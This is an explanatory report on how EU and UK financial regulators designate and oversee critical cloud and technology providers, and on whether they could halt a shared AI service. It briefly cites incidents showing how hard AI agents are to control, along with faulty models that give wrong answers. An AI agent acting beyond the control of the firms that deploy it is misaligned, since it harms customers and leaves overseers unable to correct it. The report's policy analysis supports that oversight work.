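# Oversight of critical cloud and technology providers to finance, and the power to halt AI services

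## Why financial firms depend on a few technology providers, and why regulators began to oversee them

Banks, insurers, stock exchanges and payment companies run much of their business on other companies' computers, software and artificial intelligence (AI), and a handful of technology companies supply a large part of it. Until recently, financial regulators supervised the banks but had no direct authority over these suppliers. They gained that authority through two laws, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and the UK's critical third parties regime (the UK regime), whose rules took effect the same month. Under each, public authorities can formally name a technology company as critical to finance, and financial regulators then oversee it. Such a company is called a designated provider, and the regulators are its overseers.

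Both laws mainly concern disruption, such as outages and cyberattacks. AI also raises the question of whether overseers could order a supplier to switch off a model that hundreds of banks share if it starts to behave badly. A related question is whether overseers could keep the model running for the firms that depend on it if somebody else decided to switch it off.

### Outsourcing, the cloud and rented AI

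Outsourcing means paying another company to do work that a firm could do itself. A bank might outsource its call centre or the printing of its statements. Cloud computing is a form of outsourcing in which the bank rents storage and processing power in a provider's data centres, accesses them over a network and pays for what it uses.

An AI model supplied as a service adds another layer of dependence. The model developer, the company that trained the model, keeps it on its own machines or a cloud provider's. A bank sends in a document or a question and gets back an answer, but never holds the model itself. Much generative AI reaches finance in this form, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), and firms use it for tasks such as writing code and searching for information. The supplier has a lot of control under this arrangement, because if it withdraws a model,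 every customer loses that model at once.

Renting from a cloud provider is usually sensible for any single bank. Even while warning about the cloud in 2021, Bank of England officials accepted that it could be more reliable than banks hosting all their own servers, according to Sharecast's *BoE warns of crackdown on cloud service providers to financial sector*. The trouble appears only when many banks make the same choice. Suppose a hundred banks each run their own data centre, and each centre fails for one day a year, on different dates. When one bank is down, the other ninety-nine still work. If all hundred move to one provider that fails for one day in ten years, each bank has a tenth of the downtime, but they all stop on the same day and their customers have no other bank to use.

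Financial firms are especially exposed to simultaneous failure because they owe each other money on tight deadlines. In a May 2026 speech, Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole), described how an outage can disrupt payments, stop firms from posting collateral or make them miss margin calls, which are demands for cash to back a trading position. Nervous customers may then withdraw their money, leaving firms weaker if another shock follows. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, run a forum on AI with members from industry and academia. One of its working groups suggested that contagion could unfold within minutes of a provider outage, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)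 for June.

The harm a failure does depends on substitutability, which is how easily a financial firm could switch providers or do without the service. If a bank loses a model that drafts internal emails, staff can write them instead. Losing a model that screens payments for fraud is harder to manage, because a replacement will give different answers to the same inputs and the bank has to test it before using it on real payments. To switch cloud providers, a firm has to move its data and rewrite any software that relies on the old provider's own tools.

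The evidence on how serious this problem is for AI is fairly thin. Members of the forum's working group on concentration reported few alternatives for models and computing power, but they drew partly on a survey of their own professional network. Participants also said that buying AI as finished online software may make providers even harder to replace. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the forum's earlier meeting, in February, record a discussion of vendors changing models at short notice, while firms have limited information about the models' design or update schedule. However, the Financial Policy Committee said in 2025 that the wide availability of open-source models, which firms can download and run themselves, could reduce concentration over time.

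### How much finance relies on the largest suppliers

The newest UK figures come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded and 86% of them were using AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators cautioned that differences in scope and respondents limit such comparisons.

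| Measure, UK survey | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that third parties implemented | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of systems that firms rate as highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Systems that firms rate as highly material | 16% | about 7% |

The third row matters most here, as it shows that more than half of the AI systems that matter most to firms now come from third parties. The last row softens this a little, since these highly material systems are a shrinking share of the total. But the journalist Wraight (2026) noted in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that their number had still risen. Use is also uneven, as the ten firms reporting the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer.

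The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. Firms' choice of models was therefore less concentrated than their choice of cloud in 2024. These figures count how many firms use a supplier, so they don't measure how badly losing it would affect each firm.

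The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a global survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, and that the top three cloud companies served more than 80% of industry. The model figures add up to well over 100%, so many firms already use more than one developer, which may make them less dependent on any single one. They may still be unable to move a particular task quickly from one developer to another, because a firm may use one model for coding and a different one for reading insurance claims.

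If these services failed now, mostly support work would stop. Of the 105 UK firms that answered the detailed questions on AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text), 80% had deployed some, and the same share used them to support decisions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. For sensitive jobs like placing trades, sending payments or deciding a customer's case, DIGIT reported a share of at most 9%, including use planned for the coming year. The firms expect their exposure to grow. Wraight reported that 40% rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect to within one to three years.

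### Why supervising suppliers through the banks fell short

Under the older arrangement, regulators sought information about data centres from the banks that used them, and could press suppliers through those banks. Outsourcing rules made each bank responsible for choosing and monitoring its suppliers, and called for contracts that gave both the bank and its regulator rights to information, access and audit.

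This works adequately when the supplier is small and the bank is an important customer, but a global cloud company has more bargaining power than the bank. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, complained in July 2021 that large providers could use their power over terms to be secretive and leave customers with too little information to monitor risk, and said the Bank had seen some of this. The problem has extended to AI. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements.

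Better contracts would not have solved every problem. Each bank sees only its own contract, and none has a reason to add up how many competitors use the same data centre, or to pay for protection against the damage a joint failure would do to everyone else. Having thousands of customers each audit the same facility would also waste effort. The regulator, meanwhile, had power only over the banks. It could tell one bank to find a back-up or leave a weak supplier, but telling them all to leave at once would cause the disruption it was trying to avoid. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said of providers that serve thousands of firms that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system."

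### The 2021 conclusion and the two laws

The Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring this risk since 2017, and cloud providers in particular since 2018. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record*, published on 13 July 2021, reported that a few companies dominated the cloud market and that financial institutions had sped up their plans to rely on them since the start of 2020. The UK regulators had recently tightened their rules on firms' own resilience and outsourcing, but the committee thought growing reliance on a few providers could still increase risks to stability "without greater direct regulatory oversight." It wanted additional policy measures, which, according to Bird & Bird's *Bank of England hints at new measures to deal with cloud computing*, would include a way to designate critical providers, resilience standards for them and tests against those standards.

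The committee cautioned that, without a framework covering other sectors and cooperation across borders, there were limits to what financial regulators could do alone. Cloud companies also serve hospitals, shops and governments, most of them outside any one regulator's country, and financial regulators are responsible only for finance.

The UK government took up the idea on 8 June 2022. *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022), from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, proposed powers over critical suppliers and reported that, as of 2020, over 65% of UK firms used the same four cloud providers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) observed that this would be the first direct oversight of technology providers to UK finance. Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which added it to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Bank, the FCA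 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) published final rules on 12 November 2024, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules bind a company only once the Treasury designates it. The first designations, of four cloud and technology companies, came into force on 13 July 2026, five years after the committee published its conclusion.

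The EU had started earlier. The European Commission proposed DORA in September 2020, and it became law in 2022. According to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis strengthened the sector's financial stability but dealt with technology risk only indirectly. DORA is the broader of the two laws. Most of it sets duties for financial firms, such as testing, reporting incidents and managing suppliers, and one part covers the oversight of critical providers. Three EU-level authorities run that part: the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). One of them acts as Lead Overseer for each designated provider. They named the first 19 critical providers in November 2025, as Reuters' *Amazon,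 Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported.

### Overseeing a provider without licensing it

A bank needs a licence, which UK law calls authorisation, to take deposits. The regulator can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or take it away. Much of a supervisor's everyday influence over a bank comes from these powers.

A cloud company or model developer needs no permission from a financial regulator to start selling to banks. Designation comes later, once enough of the financial sector depends on the company. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) treats removing a designation as a way of keeping the regime proportionate. A company that no longer poses a risk to the whole system leaves the list and carries on selling with fewer obligations. An overseer therefore has no licence to revoke, and any power to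 stop a service must come from elsewhere in the law.

Regulators also oversee less of a technology provider than of a bank. The UK Treasury designates a whole legal entity, but the FCA says the regulators focus on the systemically important services that the entity provides to finance, not on the rest of its business.

Financial firms are still responsible for their own suppliers. The FCA calls the UK regime a complement to firms' existing duties, and DORA requires firms to manage supplier risk as an integral part of their technology risk. Regulatory oversight of an AI supplier doesn't excuse a bank when that supplier fails, so the bank still needs its own fallback.

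### Two kinds of halt, and the argument for using them

A blanket halt stops a whole service for all its users, including uses that are working properly. For example, if a water company found contamination in the pipe under one street, shutting down the reservoir would be a blanket halt because it would also cut off every house in town with clean water. Closing only the valve for that street would be a targeted halt.

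A new version of an AI model might, for example, misread payslips in mortgage applications. A targeted halt could withdraw only that version, turn off its document reading, or suspend the service for the affected group of users. A blanket halt would switch off the whole service, including the fraud checks and coding tools that other firms run on it without trouble.

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee wrote that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of controlling AI agents, which is a reason to want the power to halt AI services. It also warned that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections across finance, which could make using that power riskier. The trade body UK Finance (2026), summarising the Bank's July report, listed a precautionary shutdown of a shared service among the events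 that could disrupt several firms at once.

The argument that financial overseers could responsibly order a blanket halt of an AI service has four steps:

1. The right providers are covered. Designation reaches the companies whose AI services finance depends on, including any model developers among them.
2. The overseers know enough. They can tell a fault that warrants a halt from one that doesn't, and they know which firms use the service and for what.
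3. The law lets them act. Some power allows them to stop the service, or to make financial firms stop using it, in time to matter.
4. A halt would do more good than harm, counting what happens to the users for whom nothing was wrong.

All four conditions have to hold, and meeting one is little evidence that the others are met. An overseer might have strong powers over a cloud company but none over the developer whose model runs on that company's servers. It might also understand a fault perfectly but have no legal power to act on it.

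The argument for preventing a halt is much the same, except that the power in step 3 is a power to keep a service running, and the balance in step 4 favours leaving it on. Overseers need less technical knowledge to stop everything than to stop only the faulty part, because nobody has to locate the fault first, but stopping everything is much harder to justify on the balance of good and harm. A narrow halt also requires the supplier to be able to switch off the faulty part alone.

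## How a provider is designated, and whether AI developers are covered

The EU and the UK both designate a provider because of the harm its failure would do to finance. In the EU, the three financial authorities apply four criteria to the technology suppliers that financial firms report using. In the UK, the Treasury decides whether a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system, usually on the regulators' recommendation. Neither test has a separate category for AI, so a model developer is judged on the same terms as a data centre operator.

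### The EU's four criteria

Article 31 of the European Union's DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), sets out the test for designation, which applies only to providers of information and communication technology (ICT) services. *The UK’s new regime for critical third party supervision*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes these as companies that provide digital and data services on an ongoing basis through ICT systems. A company hosting a model that answers a bank's questions all day fits that description, but one that drives banknotes to cash machines doesn't, however much the banks rely on it.

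The authorities must base a designation on all four of these criteria:

1. Systemic impact, meaning the damage to financial services if the provider suffered a large operational failure. The authorities look at how many financial firms it serves and the total value of those firms' assets.
2. The importance of the firms it serves. They count the customers that regulators have classed as systemically important, and consider how far other financial firms depend on those customers.
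3. Reliance for critical or important functions, which are roughly the activities a firm couldn't lose without serious damage to its finances, its services or its standing with regulators. Reliance counts even when it is indirect, through a subcontractor.
4. Substitutability. The authorities consider whether firms have real alternatives, even partial ones, and how costly, slow or risky it would be to move their data and work elsewhere.

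Wide use alone is therefore not enough for designation. A translation tool that every European bank used would do well on the first two criteria, but not on the others if the banks could replace it quickly. Article 31 contains no numerical cut-offs. It left the European Commission to specify the criteria further, and the authorities couldn't designate any provider until the Commission had done so.

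The authorities can't designate some companies, however important they are. These include financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own corporate group, providers that central banks already oversee as part of their own tasks, and providers that work in a single member state for firms active only there.

### How the authorities chose the first 19

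Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the European Supervisory Authorities collected these registers, assessed the providers with national regulators, and notified the companies they considered critical. A notified provider has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement, and the authorities may ask for more information before they decide. Oversight starts within a month of the final notice, and the provider must tell its financial customers that it has been designated critical. A provider that is not on the list may apply to join it, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

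One authority becomes the Lead Overseer, depending on which kind of financial firm holds the most assets among the provider's customers. For example, the EBA, the banking authority, would normally oversee a cloud company that mainly serves large banks.

The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025. It covered four broad kinds of supplier:

- cloud and software companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP
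- consultancies and companies that run other firms' IT: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
- telecoms and data centre companies: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Equinix and InterXion
- suppliers of financial data and software: Bloomberg, FIS and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group.

None of the 19 designated providers is mainly a developer of AI models, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to such models through their clouds. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, so they could add an AI developer without a change in the law.

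### The UK's test and the Treasury's role

Section 312L of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Treasury designate any person who provides services to licensed financial firms, payment companies or market infrastructure such as clearing houses. The Treasury may do so only if it believes that a failure or disruption of those services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system."

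In forming that opinion, the Treasury has to consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the UK economy, or to the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It also has to consider the number and type of financial firms that use them.

This test is wider than the EU's in some respects. It covers services of any kind, so a company that transports banknotes could qualify, and it covers confidence as well as stability. Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the policy statement that accompanied the regulators' final rules, records that one respondent wanted them to leave confidence out of their own definitions because it was too subjective. The regulators kept it, partly because the statute uses the word and partly because they think a loss of confidence is the most likely way for an operational incident to become financial instability. For example, if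 a shared AI model failed and several banks couldn't answer customers' questions about their accounts for two days, customers might start to suspect that a bank was short of money, even though none was at first.

In practice, the regulators usually pick the candidates. *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (Bank of England, 2024) describes their method. They first consider concentration, meaning how many firms use a supplier and how important those firms are, across finance or within one part of it. They then consider whether, and how quickly, trouble at the supplier would spread through the system. A service can be vital to one bank without passing this test.

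The regulators also consider any other factor that affects the risk, such as a lack of substitutes or a supplier's direct access to firms' assets. Such access could become a reason to designate AI suppliers in particular, as firms let AI agents work inside their systems.

The regulators don't usually recommend designating a supplier for a service whose resilience a UK authority already supervises, or a supplier that serves only its own group. They apply this rule to each service separately, so they don't automatically exclude the whole company. They also monitor suppliers that don't meet the test now but could later. For now, they rely partly on occasional data requests to firms, but their information should improve when new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers take effect on 18 March 2027 (HSF Kramer, 2026).

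After a recommendation, the company usually gets three months to put its case, and HM Treasury aims to decide within another three. Neither House of Parliament debates or approves the decision. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation, so it could designate a model developer as long as it first consulted the regulators and gave the company a chance to respond.

### The nine companies on the UK list

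The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026 (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*), and the regulators began overseeing the companies three days later. The Treasury named five more on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

| Legal entity | Main business with financial firms | Announced |
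| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing and software | July 2026 |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud computing and databases | July 2026 |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment management software | November 2026 |
| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data and trading tools | November 2026 |
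| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payment software | November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Trade processing and investor communications | November 2026 |
| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | November 2026 |

The July group are general suppliers that also serve other industries, while the November group sell specialised products to finance. As in the EU, no company on the list mainly develops AI models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are also on the EU list.

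The UK list is likely to grow, but not by much. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, and Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes them as a rolling programme. But the Treasury told Parliament it intends to designate only a small number of companies.

### The UK designates a company but oversees only some of its services

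Each UK designation names one legal entity. The Treasury told Parliament in July that a supplier consists of many entities and that part of its work was to identify the most relevant one. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, a trade article by Thomas, points out that the entities named in July are the companies that sign contracts with customers in the region, not their American parents. A bank that contracts with a different company in the same group therefore can't assume that the designation covers that contract.

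Within that entity, the regulators oversee only its "systemic third party services", the services to financial firms that meet the Treasury's test of a threat to stability or confidence. Nearly all of the regulators' main rules apply only to these services. The exception is a duty to be open and cooperative with the regulators, which covers everything the company provides to financial firms. BlackRock, for example, is best known for managing investments, but the Treasury said that oversight of the November group covers only specific services, such as certain technology platforms. BlackRock's statement referred to Aladdin, the software it supplies to other financial institutions.

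The Treasury tells each company by letter which of its services are covered, and the regulators review the selection from time to time. The announcements in July and November did not list the services, and Thomas notes that the Treasury gives no reasons for designating individual companies. The public therefore does not know whether the AI services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft are covered. This is a serious gap because the regulators might oversee a company's storage and processing power while its AI models remain outside most of the rules.

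An AI service could also be covered as part of a group of services. The regulators may treat connected services as one if their joint failure would threaten the financial system, and their rules then apply to each component that supports the group. A model built into a widely used fraud-screening service could be covered this way even if the model sold on its own would not be.

The EU's overseers can assess a wider range of services. A Lead Overseer must focus mainly on services that support firms' critical or important functions, but must also assess other services where necessary to address all the relevant risks.

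### Three ways to buy the same AI model

When a bank uses a language model to check the documents in loan applications, overseers' authority over the model's developer depends a lot on how the bank bought the model.

A bank might buy an AI model directly from its developer. Neither law rules out designating a developer that sells this way. In the EU, the developer would be supplying an ICT service, and the largest developers probably have enough customers to meet that criterion, given how many financial firms already use their models. The criteria on critical functions and substitutability are harder to meet while firms use AI mostly for support work and many buy from more than one developer.

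The UK test leads to a similar result. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the regime could cover an AI provider if the failure of its services would put financial stability at risk. Breeden also reported the Financial Policy Committee's latest assessment that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". This assessment is the best public explanation for why the UK list has no AI developers, though the Treasury hasn't given it as the reason.

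Both tests are also mainly about services that stop working. The EU's first criterion refers to an operational failure to provide services, which fits an outage much better than a model that stays online and gives wrong answers. However, the FCA thinks the UK regime can cover a flawed model that many firms share.

The bank might instead get the same model through a designated cloud provider. The bank's contract is then with a company that financial authorities already oversee. In the EU, the purchase also counts towards designating the developer, because the third criterion includes indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a developer could in principle be designated as critical without any direct contract with a bank.

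In the UK, the cloud provider has to manage the risks in its own supply chain. The strictest requirements concern "Key Nth Party providers", the regulators' term for companies in the supply chain that are essential to a systemic service. An AI developer could be one, but only if the cloud provider's AI service counts as systemic. Even then, the duty falls on the cloud provider, and the developer has no duties of its own to the regulators.

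This coverage is limited, because many developers rent computers from the same clouds to run models they sell directly. When a bank buys from one of these developers, its contract is with the developer, and the cloud company is the developer's supplier. The overseers can ask the cloud company whether its data centres are resilient, but they have no designated company to ask about the model.

Finally, the developer might belong to the same group as the cloud provider, as at Google, which trains its own models and sells them through its cloud business. The EU authorities apply their criteria to the services of the whole group, so it matters little which subsidiary trains the model and which sells it. The group then names one legal entity to deal with the Lead Overseer.

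Which company in the group provides the model matters more in the UK, because the Treasury has designated only Google Cloud EMEA Limited. If that company sells the model to a bank, the model is one of its services, and the main rules apply if the service is systemic. The staff who train the model may work for a company in the group that has not been designated. Regulators can still get information from that company, because their information-gathering powers cover other members of a designated provider's group.

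The argument for a halt therefore starts from a premise that is only partly true, that the right providers are covered. Overseers can reach some AI services through the large cloud companies, and have the best access where the cloud company also makes the model. The laws also allow developers that sell directly to banks to be designated, but no such company is among the UK's nine designated providers or the EU's first 19.

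### The Treasury Committee's demand and what came of it

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, said in a January 2026 report on AI in financial services that the Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. It said it was not clear why the Treasury had been so slow to use powers it had held for over a year. It also wanted the Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

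The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of 2026, HSF Kramer reports. It did not commit to including AI companies in that first group.

In a letter giving the Bank's reply to the same report, Breeden rejected the committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, and said that Treasury officials were gathering the evidence they needed to decide on designations. On the committee's other request, she said that the Financial Policy Committee would keep monitoring the regime, but she did not promise that it would use its power of recommendation.

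The Treasury then moved faster than it had said it would, and had named all nine companies six weeks before the end of the year. Whether it did what the committee wanted depends on what counts as a major AI provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models, so on a generous reading the Treasury had already designated several of the biggest AI suppliers by July. However, the committee listed AI and cloud providers separately, and the UK list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which financial firms use widely. That reading also assumes that regulators are overseeing the three cloud companies' AI services, which outsiders can't check.

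In July, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the first four designations and said that the government might at some point need to consider designating specific AI firms. This was much softer than the January deadline.

One argument for waiting is that the Treasury can't lawfully designate a company just because it might become critical one day. It has to believe that a failure of the company's current services could threaten stability or confidence, and the Financial Policy Committee's April assessment suggests that this isn't true of most uses of advanced AI. Designation also costs the company time and money, and regulators would have to spread their attention over more suppliers.

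The argument against waiting is that firms' reliance on AI is growing quickly. The Mills Review, an independent review for the FCA, predicts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030, and recommended closer coordination between the UK regime and the rules on firms' own resilience. If the regulators recommended a developer for designation in January 2027, the Treasury would usually decide in about July, and the company would then have a transitional period before some of the rules applied. The Treasury can go faster in a particular case, but it still has to consult the regulators and hear from the company first, so it can't use designation as an emergency measure on the day a model fails.

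## What overseers learn about providers, and what they still cannot see

Before halting an AI service, an overseer would need to know how sound the provider is, including whether a reported fault is real and whether the provider can fix it. It would also need to know which financial firms use the service and for what, and how stopping it would affect them and everyone else. The EU and UK regimes produce a lot of information about providers' soundness, much less about firms' dependence on them, and very little about the effects of deliberately stopping a service.

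Providers and banks each hold part of the information overseers need. Suppose a cloud company finds that an update has made one of its AI models misread dates. Its engineers can describe the fault exactly, but they probably don't know which banks use the model to check loan documents and which use it to draft emails. Each bank knows what it uses the model for, but not how many competitors do the same. Overseers can ask both sides, so what they know when a fault appears depends largely on what they asked for in advance.

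### How sound the provider is

Under the European Union's DORA, the Lead Overseer assesses how well each designated provider manages the technology risks it creates for financial firms. This includes the security, availability and quality of the provider's services, the physical security of its data centres, its recovery plans, its handling of incidents, its testing and audits, and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. The Lead Overseer writes an annual oversight plan for each provider.

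The Lead Overseer's simplest tool is a request for information. A provider doesn't have to answer an informal request, but any answer it gives must not mislead. If the Lead Overseer issues a formal decision, the provider must supply the requested information, which can include contracts, audit reports, incident reports and details of the companies it has outsourced work to. The provider can challenge the decision before the European authorities' Board of Appeal and the Court of Justice. Penalties for withholding information cannot start for at least 30 days, so an unwilling company could hold out for weeks while a fault continued. The Lead Overseer must consult the Oversight Forum, a committee of the European authorities and national regulators, before it uses these powers.

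The Lead Overseer can also investigate a provider by examining and copying its records, summoning its representatives to explain them, and interviewing anyone else who agrees to talk. Its inspectors can enter the provider's premises, and seal rooms and records while they work. They normally give reasonable notice, but can skip it in an emergency or when notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. A joint examination team does much of this work, with members from the European authorities and from the competent authorities (national regulators or the European Central Bank) that supervise the provider's financial customers. The Lead Overseer has three months after an investigation or inspection to adopt its recommendations.

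The UK regulators start with each designated provider's own assessment of how far it complies with the rules, which it submits first in interim form and then every year. Responding to the draft rules, UK Finance (2024) said the proposed three-month deadline might be impractical for some providers. According to the Bank of England's description of the oversight approach, the regulators accept that a first self-assessment will be less developed than later ones and that a provider may be unable to show full compliance.

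The regulators can check a provider's claims by asking for regular data on service availability, audit reports, committee papers, and records of near misses too small to report as incidents. They can carry out "deep dive" reviews of one provider or compare several on the same topic. For example, they could compare how Amazon, Google and Microsoft test updates to their AI models. The regulators also plan to use their information powers on services that are not yet systemic but could become so through rapid adoption. They could therefore study a cloud company's AI services before most of the rules apply to those services.

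Section 312P of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the regulators legal powers to obtain information. They can require it from a designated provider and other companies in its group, as long as they reasonably need it for their oversight. They can commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom either the regulators or the provider may appoint. If they suspect a breach of the rules, they can appoint investigators, and with sworn evidence they can seek a warrant to enter premises.

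Overseers learn far more from these tools about whether a service will stay up than about whether an AI model's answers are right. A model can misread payslips while the provider's servers run normally and its availability figures look excellent. A bank that approves the wrong mortgages as a result is more likely than the overseers to notice the problem.

The UK regime touches on the problem in *SS6/24*, a joint supervisory statement in which the Bank of England (2024) and its fellow regulators set out what they expect of providers. They describe several firms relying on one provider's AI model, which then begins to perform worse because its data have changed. They call this decline "model drift" and say it could have widespread consequences across the financial system.

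The rule on changes to a service may be the most useful for AI. A provider must assess the risk of any change to a systemic service, test the change and approve it before introducing it. The regulators also expect the provider to plan in advance for a change that goes wrong, for instance by reversing it, and to monitor for problems afterwards. For a systemic AI service, the provider should therefore have a record of each significant model update, with test results and a way to restore the previous version. An overseer would want these when deciding whether to withdraw a version. However, the provider designs the tests, and they may not cover the documents or customers with which the model fails.

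### Inspecting a provider abroad

The largest designated cloud companies have American parents, and a Lead Overseer can't simply turn up at an American office. DORA keeps part of each company within reach by requiring a designated provider from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there within 12 months. Financial firms may not use its services otherwise. If dealing with the subsidiary and visiting premises in the EU aren't enough, Article 36 allows an inspection elsewhere on four conditions:

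- The Lead Overseer considers the inspection necessary to do its job fully.
- The inspection relates directly to technology services for financial firms in the EU.
- The provider consents.
- The relevant authority in the host country has received official notice and has not objected.

Even with consent, inspectors can do less outside the EU than inside it. They can enter premises, copy records and interview people who agree to it. They can't seal rooms, ask for records of telephone and data traffic, or compel the provider's representatives to give explanations. If the inspection doesn't happen, the Lead Overseer works from the facts and documents it has, explains what it was unable to do, and takes the gap into account in its recommendations. The provider therefore has some reason to consent, but a host government faces no similar consequence for objecting.

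A refused visit probably matters less for an AI model than for a data centre. Someone has to go to a data centre to check its generators, but the Lead Overseer can demand a model's test results, update logs and internal reports from the provider remotely. The main reason to visit would be to check that these documents were complete, because the Lead Overseer would otherwise have to trust the provider.

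The UK doesn't require a foreign provider to open a British subsidiary. Its rules cover a systemic service wherever the provider runs it, and the regulators can request documents from the rest of the group. But a British warrant has no force at a data centre in Virginia, so an inspection there would again depend on the company's cooperation.

Overseers can also learn from each other. Without some coordination, the five companies on both the EU and UK lists would get many of the same questions twice. The UK regulators and the three European authorities have signed a memorandum of understanding, which is listed in the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. It sets out how they will share information and coordinate oversight, including during cyberattacks and power cuts, according to RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight*.

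The UK regulators had already planned for this kind of sharing. They may consider information that a provider has given its Lead Overseer, and may accept an incident report written for another authority if it contains what the UK rules require. If the law prevents a provider from passing on information, they may ask the other authority for it directly.

A memorandum like this helps each side see information the other already holds. It does not help with a site in the United States, because American authorities are not party to it. For inspections there, DORA requires the European authorities to make separate cooperation arrangements with the host country, and those arrangements cannot create legal obligations for the EU or its member states.

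### Which firms and functions depend on it

The EU's best source on financial firms' dependence on technology providers is the register that each firm keeps of its technology contracts. The firm must keep it up to date and mark which contracts support critical or important functions. At least once a year, it reports to its competent authority on its new contracts, the types of supplier and the functions involved. The authority can ask for the full register at any time. Firms must also tell the authority in good time when they plan a new contract for a critical function, or when an existing function becomes critical.

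Each year the competent authorities send combined figures to the Oversight Forum, which uses them to assess how far finance depends on particular suppliers. Annual figures are frequent enough for choosing which companies to designate, but they may be too slow for AI, because a tool that a few banks are testing in the spring could be in daily use at hundreds of firms before the next figures arrive.

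The UK won't have a comparable source until its new reporting rules take effect in March 2027. Until then, the regulators rely on firms' notices about important outsourcing contracts, ordinary supervision and occasional data requests. For AI they also have the Bank and FCA survey, which Breeden told MPs provides "crucial ongoing insight". The survey shows patterns across the industry well, but an overseer dealing with a faulty model would need to know which banks use it.

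Incident reports have been patchy too. *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*, an account of the new UK framework, reports that many firms were unclear about which incidents to report, when to report them and what to include. It also reports that over 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. Under the new rules, firms will report in a consistent form, which should make it easier to notice when several of them report the same supplier's failure.

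Providers can't fill the gap from their own records. A cloud company knows how much computing power a bank uses, but it often can't tell whether a server is running the bank's payments or its staff newsletter. Cloud contracts commonly divide responsibility along the same line, with the provider running the platform and the customer looking after what it builds there. The UK regulators warn that this model wasn't designed with systemic risk in mind. They want designated providers to encourage customers to say which services they rely on for important business and how quickly they would need them restored, but customers can decline.

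### Which AI model a bank is using

A register of contracts may not show which AI model a bank uses, because one cloud contract can cover many services, including models from several developers. Suppose a bank uses one of these models to check payments for fraud, then switches to another developer's model under the same contract. The supplier and the business function also stay the same, so the bank's register might not change. If the second model later developed a fault, an overseer searching the registers for banks that use it could miss this one.

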